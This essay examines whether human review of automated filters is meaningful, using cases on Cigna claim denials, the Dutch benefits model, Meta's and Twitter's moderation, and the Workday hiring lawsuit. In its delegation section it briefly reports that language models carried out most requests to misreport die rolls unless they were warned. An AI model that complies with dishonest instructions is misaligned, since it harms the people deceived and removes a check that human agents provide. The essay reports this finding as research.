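The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned right answers at about the same rate, 7%, with and without time pressure, though their errors seemed larger when they had to hurry. Workplace review can be much faster than experimenters would allow.

ProPublica, an American newsroom, described an extreme case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna, a large health insurer, used a system called PXDX to compare the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match on Cigna's lists, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of the company's doctors. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

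According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors signed the denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 20 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

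Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. But patients could still receive the bill. PXDX appears to have been a simple matching program rather than a language model like those now used as AI judges, but a better model would not have made the doctors' signatures more meaningful.

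The claims that Cigna wrongly denied were all in the doctors' queue, where a doctor had the authority to approve them. Reviewers can correct errors in the cases a filter sends them, but these doctors failed to because the company had arranged the work so that they could sign without reading. Cigna's records would still show a doctor's decision on every claim.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. California also passed a law in 2024, in force since January 2025, under which only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny care as medically unnecessary. But doctors already signed Cigna's denials, so such a law helps only if regulators also check how the doctors reached their decisions.

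### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch officials who reviewed applications for childcare benefits may have had time to read the files, but they did not know why those files had been selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax administration used from 2013 to look for errors and fraud in the applications. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise the score.

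The officials received no explanation of the score, so they couldn't tell whether an application had come to them because of an odd figure or because of the applicant's nationality, and they couldn't dismiss a bad reason. An official who knows only that a family was scored as high-risk will probably look for anything that might justify the suspicion, and a long form usually contains some small mistake. The tax administration could stop the benefit over a mistake such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros.

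This model was a true filter, but it harmed the people it selected, whereas a hiring filter mainly harms the people it leaves out. The unselected applications still mattered, because officials who saw only high-risk files had nothing to compare them with. If they had also read a random sample of low-scoring applications, they might have found the same minor mistakes and realised that the model was selecting families by nationality.

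The scandal involved much more than the model and affected tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. In December 2021 the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. A parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed the families. The officials' review had not prevented any of the harm. The accountability that followed was on an unusual scale, but it came years later and fell mostly on institutions.

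### How people behave when they delegate

The people who configure a filter hand over decisions that they would otherwise have to make or defend themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this makes it easier to act badly. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways. The results were almost the same in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants:

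| Who reported the die rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine trained on a dataset that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine with a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who cheated with explicit rules had to write that a 2 should become a 6, while those who used the dial only had to ask for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people never have to spell out the dishonest part. A manager who asks a vendor to cut the number of applications by 90% is in a similar position because they never have to name a good applicant to reject.

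The comparison has limits. Participants could not know exactly what a middle setting on the dial would do, so some may have misjudged it. They were also taking a few cents from researchers, while a manager who sets a threshold usually breaks no rule.

Another study suggests that the form of the instruction matters more than whether a machine carries it out. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked no more of machines than of people. Human agents often refused to cheat outright, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The language models, which newer ones have since replaced, carried out 79% to 98% of such requests unless the researchers added a warning. The most effective warning was a firm ban on misreporting. A recruiter told to ignore everyone with a career gap might object or complain to a colleague,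 and an employer that gives the instruction to an AI judge loses that check.

These experiments measured what people did, not how responsible they felt. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, asked about feelings directly. In their game, participants chose how to divide money with somebody else, sharing the decision with either another person or a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt, and had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on how they divided the money. People may therefore delegate bad behaviour more readily to a machine without feeling any less responsible when they share a decision with one.

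### Whom other people blame

Delegating to another person can reduce blame. Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* reports experiments in which participants could choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to somebody else. Other participants could then punish them. Delegating shifted some of the punishment away from the person who had handed over the choice, and this was a strong motive for doing so.

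*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own performance or a delegate's would determine another player's payment. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate. The affected player could then give the delegator money or take money away. When the delegate did well, it made no difference whether it was a person or an algorithm. When it did badly, delegators who had relied on the algorithm fared significantly better than those who had relied on a person. Participants don't seem to have expected this, since they were not noticeably more willing to delegate to a machine than to a person.

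Research on advice gives conflicting results. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarizes research at MIT that used scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which a human decision appeared racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed to the decision. The reduction was about as large as for advice from another person, although participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

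Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found that an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame. They asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver later kills a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9% more if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more if the judge had ignored an algorithm that recommended prison. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The differences were small, and a second experiment found no significant effect on average. In that experiment, respondents who thought the judge had left the decision to the algorithm blamed the judge more for neglecting a duty, which may partly explain the first result.

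The two findings may be compatible. The MIT scenarios suggested prejudice, and an algorithm's involvement offers a more innocent explanation for a biased decision. Ozer and colleagues described an honest misjudgement, which needed no such explanation. A judge's whole job is also to decide, and people may expect more independence from a judge than from a recruiter. No experiment has settled which of these differences matters.

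Blame for a filter could follow either pattern. A recruiter who decides from a shortlist resembles the judge, and might take the blame for a poor hire as the nearest human in a moral crumple zone. A manager who lets the software reject applicants resembles Feier and colleagues' delegators, and might be forgiven more easily for using a machine. But the players in that experiment knew that somebody had chosen to delegate and could punish that person. Rejected applicants seldom know who set the threshold. Agency laundering depends on that ignorance, so experiments in which everyone knows who made which choice can't measure how well it works.

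### Human oversight in law

Many laws nevertheless rely on a human overseer. Green examined 41 official policies on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they took one of three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

There are two objections to policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The first is that people can't do this reliably, because they judge a model's accuracy badly and often overrule it when it is right. In London, for example, police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system believed them three times as often as the matches were correct. The second is that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe, and shifts responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose it to junior staff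 who did not. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. The service could then take credit for the algorithm's precision and point to staff review to excuse the algorithm's mistakes.

The second objection is persuasive even to readers who doubt the first. The evidence about human ability is more mixed than Green allows, as the Allegheny and Jobindex results show. It also depends on the comparison, since people in his own experiment with Chen did better with the model than without it. But even a capable reviewer has no control over which system an agency buys, so an oversight rule that covers only the reviewer leaves that choice unexamined.

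The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known rule of this kind. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and those that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits, but not ordinary content moderation. It mainly binds the provider, meaning the vendor, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

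- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The vendor can build some of these safeguards into the product and leave others to the deployer. Most of the deployer's own duties are in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the vendor's instructions, and to monitor how the system performs.

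A deployer's training course on automation bias may change very little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system's work. Explaining a model's output may not help either. In some of the studies he reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment with parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness helped. The Act's demand for authority and support is more promising. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but if their workload allowed only 1.2 seconds for each one, they had little support for reviewing it.

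Article 14 is less clear about cases that the filter discards. A low score is an output that the overseer must be able to reverse, so it seems that somebody must at least be able to open a rejected application. But the article doesn't require anyone to do so, and it doesn't set how often they should. Its only fixed procedure covers systems that identify people from their faces or bodies at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That procedure checks the matches a system reports but doesn't find those it missed.

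Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should publish its reasons and evidence that the planned oversight works, then wait for public approval. To meet this standard for a filter, an agency would have to test whether its staff find the cases the filter wrongly removed, as well as whether they make good decisions about the cases in their queue.

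## Content moderation

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) is a decision about a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short clip in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women. The clip was part of an album that also named her and several other women at a protest against the far right. Together, the clip and album drew more than 5,000 views.

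The councillor and one other person reported the clip as bullying and harassment. It then went through four steps:

| Step | Result | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Two people report the clip | It stays up and no person looks at it | Meta's systems, which don't prioritise it for human review |
| Both appeal to Meta | The same | Meta's systems again |
| The second person appeals to the Board | Meta leaves it up without an AI label | Meta's specialists, once the Board has raised the case |
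| The Board rules on 17 September 2026 | Meta must remove it | A majority of the Board |

### Who left the councillor's video up

For roughly the first six months, nobody decided to leave this clip up, but Meta's staff had already decided how to rank reports and how many reviewers to employ. They had also designed an appeal process that let a model again keep the case from reaching a person, so the councillor's appeal met the same obstacle as her report.

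Meta's ranking rules may explain the low priority. Meta ranks posts partly by how fast they spread, and this one spread slowly. Both reports also alleged bullying, and the Board agreed that Meta's bullying rules did not require removal, because they protect public figures less than private individuals. The Board instead found hate speech against refugees. If Meta's systems scored the clip mainly as possible bullying, they may have scored it correctly and still missed the hate speech.

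Humans first ruled on the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, which the Board announced in May in *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). Meta gives its specialists' reasons in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a page with the same title as the Board's decision. They read the clip as a claim about some refugees rather than all of them, and thought it was meant as comedy. Meta also told the Board that the post had received little engagement, which counted against labelling it. The post's small audience had probably also made earlier human review less likely.

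A moderator who opened the clip in November might therefore have left it up too. Even on the Board, a minority thought that the clip attacked the councillor's supposed views rather than refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. So the case is weak evidence that human review would have produced a different result. But a review in November would have given the councillor a decision with reasons that she could dispute. Meta did not conceal from the Board that its systems had passed over the clip, so this isn't a clear case of agency laundering. Still, only the people who chose the ranking rules and the staffing could explain why the systems passed it over.

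Fact-checking queues can fail in the same way. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a doctored protest video that about 100,000 people viewed. Meta's systems flagged the video and queued it for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because of the "high volume of posts".

*Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board ruled on a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner on the same day as the councillor's, and made nine recommendations. The Board wants Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026). Meta must respond to recommendations within 60 days but doesn't have to accept them. Unless Meta also adds reviewers, prioritising AI content will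 delay the review of other reports.

### An audit of one day on Twitter

The Board picks cases for their importance, so its cases can't show how often platforms miss violations. Tonneau and colleagues set out to measure this on Twitter. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought the company. From these they drew 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The researchers estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages.

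Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The data don't show whether Twitter or the users deleted the other 20%. Suspension is the clearest sign that Twitter acted, and the company had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

Twitter was much more active against other violations. After adjusting for differences among tweets and among their authors, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. With the same adjustments, they found no reliable difference between hate speech and neutral tweets. Violent hate did not disappear more often than other hate, though the sample contained too few violent tweets to detect a small difference.

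They then tested whether automated detection could have done better. No threshold on any model gave both high precision and high recall. The most common error was confusing hate speech with merely offensive language, such as profanity that didn't target a protected group. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech, but only by flagging many harmless tweets as well.

The same models were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Suppose 290 of 100,000 tweets are hateful. The 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would include about 145 of those. A platform that automatically deleted all 3,200 would remove more than 3,000 tweets that weren't hateful and miss half of the hateful ones. If people read the 3,200 instead, they would find hateful tweets at nearly 16 times the rate they would in a random sample.

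Tonneau and colleagues simulated such an arrangement, in which moderators start with the tweets that have the highest value of

**predicted hatefulness × log(1 + engagement).**

Engagement, measured as the number of likes, replies, retweets and quote tweets in a tweet's first ten minutes, is a proxy for how many people see it. With the number of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023, the arrangement prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. It made a real difference in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated".

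The formula gives a score of zero to any tweet that gets no reaction within ten minutes, however hateful, and two-thirds of the hateful tweets got none in that time. This suits the aim of reducing exposure, because about 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. But like other rankings by audience, it neglects abuse that few people see. Having moderators review 80% of all hateful tweets would cost an estimated 16.6% of Twitter's revenue, about twice the 7.9% needed to prevent 80% of the engagement with them.

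### Whether money or technology was the limit

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. They estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would cost about $66 million a year, or about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover.

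The figure of 24.5% depends on assumptions that pull it in both directions:

| Assumption in the simulation | Likely effect on the 24.5% |
|---|---|
| Three people review every tweet | Too low, since many platforms use one reviewer, and the same staff could then read three times as many tweets |
| Staffing is as X reported it in 2023, after large job cuts | Too low for September 2022 |
| Reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read | Too high |
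| Reviewers act before anyone else sees the tweet | Too high |
| The same ten minutes of engagement rank the tweets and measure the result | Too high, unless early engagement closely predicts later engagement |

The simulation's last assumption is that moderators can choose tweets by the engagement those tweets have already received and also prevent that same engagement. In practice, moderators could prevent only the engagement that came afterwards.

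These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The cost estimates are more reliable. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the number of moderators needed to prevent 80% of exposure in all eight languages falls from 21,665 to 7,222. On the other hand, the cost estimates include wages but not managers, training or software.

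Technical limits still matter in some languages. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the models ranked Arabic tweets poorly. A better model would make the same protection cheaper, so money and technology aren't entirely separate explanations. The conclusion is convincing for English and German, where a large improvement looks affordable with the models existing at the time.

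Whether a fine makes moderation worthwhile depends on its likelihood as well as its size. If a company looks only at the money, spending 1.3% of revenue to avoid a fine of 10% pays off only when the chance of that fine is above 13%. Germany had a law at the time with fines of up to €50 million, but hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages not covered by such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this was because the authorities had fined companies for procedural failures rather than for failing to remove content.

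The best evidence for their conclusion is the audit's finding that the same company, in the same months, acted against scams far more often than against hate. Most of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for signs of automated accounts, though scammers may be easier to catch from their accounts' behaviour. No moderator decided to leave the Arabic tweets up. The managers who divided the staff between languages and types of violation came closest to making that decision, and they could make it without reading the tweets.

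### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta is now trying to reduce its need for human reviewers, who are in short supply. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply moderators. It said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the company previously covered around 80 languages.

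People would still make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's examples are reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. Its examples don't include appeals like the councillor's, from somebody who wants a post removed.

The plans had grown more ambitious by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) refers instead to 90% of the staff, which is a much larger claim. If those formats made up a fifth of all review work, 90% of their workload would be 18% of the total. Hutchinson also reports, citing Axios, that AI already did half of Meta's content review.

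MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes Meta's plan as rerouting requests for human review to language models. A case that gets through the filter to the review queue may then go to an AI judge, and a person sees it only if that judge or some other rule passes it on.

An AI judge could help with discarded cases. It doesn't need 72 seconds per post, so a company could have it examine posts that human reviewers would never have reached. It could have watched the councillor's clip on the day she reported it, although it might have left the clip up, as Meta's specialists did.

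Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had not gone smoothly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. They say the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. They also say users find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. One employee who tried to raise a problem with other teams found that those teams no longer existed. These are the impressions of people whose jobs the systems threaten, but who are also the most likely to see the errors.

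The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta had meanwhile abandoned the most aggressive part of a wider plan to replace employees' work with AI because the technology did not deliver the expected results. The plan covered many kinds of work, so this is weak evidence about moderation in particular.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

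In response, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. If both figures are right, the systems wrongly remove fewer posts and miss fewer violations, which would be a real improvement. Meta's figures and the employees' claims could both be right.

An average can conceal a decline in some languages. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes in a test, 900 of them on English posts:

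| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
| All other languages | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | **13% fewer** |

These numbers are invented, but they would produce both Meta's figure and the employees' complaint about other languages. In March, Meta had promised to deploy the systems once they "consistently" did better than its current methods, which an average improvement of 13% doesn't establish.

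The number of decisions also matters, because a more accurate system can still make more mistakes if it decides more cases. If 13% is a reduction in the error rate, and AI systems decide 50% more cases than people did, users would face about 30% more wrong decisions in total.

The second figure needs a baseline. If reviewers find 60% of violations, finding 10% more raises that to 66%. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, and 10% more would be 5.5%. To find the baseline, Meta would have to test both people and AI on a random sample of all posts, including discarded ones. That would probably be a harder test, since Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on a representative sample than on the curated collections researchers often use.

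Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. If Meta's policy staff do this, the test measures agreement with Meta's reading of its rules. Leaving the councillor's clip up would have counted as correct until September 2026 and as a missed violation afterwards. An outside panel that judged posts without knowing whether a person or a model had decided them would give more independent answers.

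Meta's moderators may have worked quickly and alone, so a model that outperforms them might still do worse than a model working with a well-supported reviewer. Tonneau and colleagues favour that combination, in which AI selects content for review and people decide what to do with it. They argue that moderation without human review leaves up more hate and removes more legitimate speech. Meta's figures would contradict this only if the company had tested the combination.

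The Oversight Board's co-chairs had asked for much of this evidence when Meta first announced the change. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for moderators. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, audit how the systems perform in practice and accept independent oversight. In October, the Board announced its own research on how companies should use language models for content moderation, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

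Meta's statement adds that people can appeal decisions they think are wrong. The councillor appealed, but no person reviewed the appeal. To show that appeals correct the new systems' mistakes, Meta would have to say how many appeals a person reads and how often that person reverses the decision.

### Changing what reviewers see

Some researchers have tried to improve the queue that moderators review instead of replacing the moderators. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a system called Venire for Reddit's volunteer moderators. It uses a model trained on records of their past decisions to predict whether they would disagree about a post, whereas most filters predict whether the post breaks a rule. Venire sends the likely disagreements to a panel of moderators. In the researchers' evaluations, this made decisions more consistent and revealed disagreements that would otherwise have gone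 unnoticed.

Venire addresses a problem that more accurate models can't solve. When a rule is vague, a single moderator's decision depends partly on who happened to open the post, but the log records it the same way as any other decision. A panel at least leaves evidence that the case was difficult. The councillor's clip would have been a good candidate for a panel, since Meta's specialists and the Board's majority and minority all read it differently.

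Panels are expensive, but a platform needn't use them for everything. The capacity formula shows the difference for a team that can complete 40,000 reviews a day:

| Who reviews each case | Cases covered per day |
|---|---|
| One person | 40,000 |
| Three people for every case | 13,333 |
| Three people for the most disputed tenth, one for the rest | 33,333 |

The selective panel covers 17% fewer cases than a single reviewer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the model predicts disagreement, and a model trained on past decisions learns only about cases that somebody reviewed. Volunteers who share a community may also have more reason to discuss a difficult post than employees with a target to meet.

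Moderators often need more than the post itself to make a decision. *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, a study of Reddit's moderation queue, surveyed 110 moderators who together looked after more than 400 communities. Some worked through the queue as a daily checklist, while others used it to spot patterns across their community, such as a quarrel spreading between threads. No single ordering of the queue would suit all of them. Many found that the queue gave them too little information to decide, and they relied on outside tools to fill the gaps. Moderators who can open the surrounding conversation and reorder their work have more control over the outcome, so it is fairer to hold them accountable for a bad decision.

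A platform could mix a few randomly chosen discards into every queue without marking them. Moderators would then see some of what the filter discarded, which neither a panel nor a better screen shows them. If one post in 20 came from the discards, a moderator who reads 400 posts a day would see 20 of them, and a team of 100 would check 2,000 a day using 5% of its working time. Moderators couldn't defer to the filter because they wouldn't know which posts it had discarded.

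## Hiring

A discarded job application sits in the employer's database, and often only the applicant has any reason to ask about it, whereas a discarded post stays online, where somebody can still report it. Applicants who do ask may find that the employer and its software vendor each treat the decision as the other's. The main test of whether the vendor can be held liable is Mobley v. Workday, an American lawsuit that began in February 2023.

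### Between the application and the recruiter

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Its AI screening features are optional, and some customers leave them off. Baltimore's city government is one of these, as Marbella (2026) reports in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. Where an employer does use screening software, it can do up to five things before a recruiter opens a file:

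| Step | What the software does | How an applicant can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares the skills in the CV with those in the job posting | The CV describes a skill in words that the software doesn't connect with the posting |
| Scoring | Attaches a number or label to the match | The score is low, or the software can't produce one |
| Sorting | Puts the best matches first | The recruiter stops reading before reaching the file |
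| Rejecting | Closes the application and sends an email | Nobody checks whether the rule behind the rejection made sense |
| Resurfacing | Searches past applicants when a new job opens | The software passes over someone who would have suited the new job |

Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature labels each match "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Another feature, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday's website has advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, which means closing their applications. But the company has argued in court that its AI cannot reject anyone unless the employer plays some part.

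Errors in resurfacing are the hardest to notice, because a person the software passes over has not applied for the new job, gets no rejection and may never learn that the job existed.

### When a low label works as a rejection

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software labels 50 of them "strong". The recruiter reads those 50 files, interviews eight people and hires one. When the vacancy closes, the system emails the other 399 applicants. The employer can truthfully say that the software rejected no one, although the recruiter considered only 49 of those applicants and nobody opened the other 350 files.

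The recruiter had time for only 50 files, so 350 people would miss out whatever the software did, but its labels determined which 350. Applicants marked "unable to score" did as badly as those marked "low", although the software had produced no assessment of them.

It is hard to say how often this happens. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before any human review, but that range includes employers whose tools reject only 1%. The survey would also probably miss the 350 people in the example, because no tool formally rejected them.

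### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

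A rejection at that hour suggests that a machine sent it, but not that AI was involved. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the company's application form asked for a date of birth, and its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. These rejections required only one simple rule, which the company had set.

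The string of failures is suggestive too, but competition could also explain it. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs later cited testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this average chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. If the chance were 2%, which is plausible for popular office jobs, 13% of them would get none.

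### The vendor as the employer's agent

In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday might be an "employment agency", one of the kinds of organisation that federal discrimination law covers. According to the law firm Proskauer, he tried again in February with two more theories, including that Workday acted as an agent of the employers.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory on 12 July 2024. Her reasoning had four steps:

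1. The discrimination statutes apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.
2. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer. An outside company that takes over such a function can therefore be liable as an employer itself.
3. Nothing in the statutes distinguishes an agent that reads CVs from one that supplies software to do it.
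4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed these functions to its software.

Lin compared the case with an earlier pension case, in which an outside administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court held that the administrator could be liable. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation.

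But she said that the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. According to Mobley, Workday's software does take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Apparently nobody would be, unless the vendor counts as an agent. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The vendor in this example is plainly to blame, so the gap is only in whom the law lets an applicant sue, though it resembles the responsibility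 gap that philosophers describe.

The hypothetical concerns intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed that claim in Mobley's own case because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted a discriminatory result. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Those claims don't require proof of intent, so an applicant could already sue an employer that didn't know what its software was doing. For disparate impact, the agent theory mostly adds a second defendant. That still matters to someone in Mobley's position, who would otherwise have to sue more than 100 employers separately over what he believes is one cause.

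### The rulings from 2024 to 2026

| Ruling | What Lin allowed | What she dismissed or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability, with Workday as the employers' agent | Claims of intentional discrimination, and the theory that Workday is an employment agency |
| May 2025 | A preliminary group claim for applicants aged 40 and over | Workday's argument that nobody could belong to the group |
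| March 2026 | Age claims by job applicants as well as employees | Some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, which the plaintiffs could rewrite |
| June 2026 | The rewritten California and disability claims | A new claim about Asian American applicants, and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff |

None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. At each stage, Lin asked whether the plaintiffs' claims could go forward if their allegations were true. Workday was right when it said, as KEYT reported, that the May 2025 ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence".

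The May 2025 ruling is the most important for discarded cases. It created a collective, a group claim that people have to opt into, for applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that it doesn't make recommendations, so the group had no members. Lin disagreed, and wrote that somebody with a "low" label could count. To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

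- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Lin left the lawyers to work out whether a label of "good" or "fair" is a recommendation. Although the product has no official threshold, they are in effect being asked where its threshold lies.

She also explained that such an applicant's injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms, whether or not the person would have got the job. Applicants who want the court to change how the software works therefore don't have to prove that they were qualified, though those who want money might. This fits the 350 applicants whose files no recruiter opened, since none of them could show what a recruiter would have thought.

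Workday also argued that the federal age law protects employees but not applicants. Two appeals courts elsewhere had ruled that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under it. Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, which Workday took as a sign that the law didn't already cover them. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July Workday lost its bid for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023). An appeals court could still side with Workday later, which would end the age claim regardless of how the software treats older applicants.

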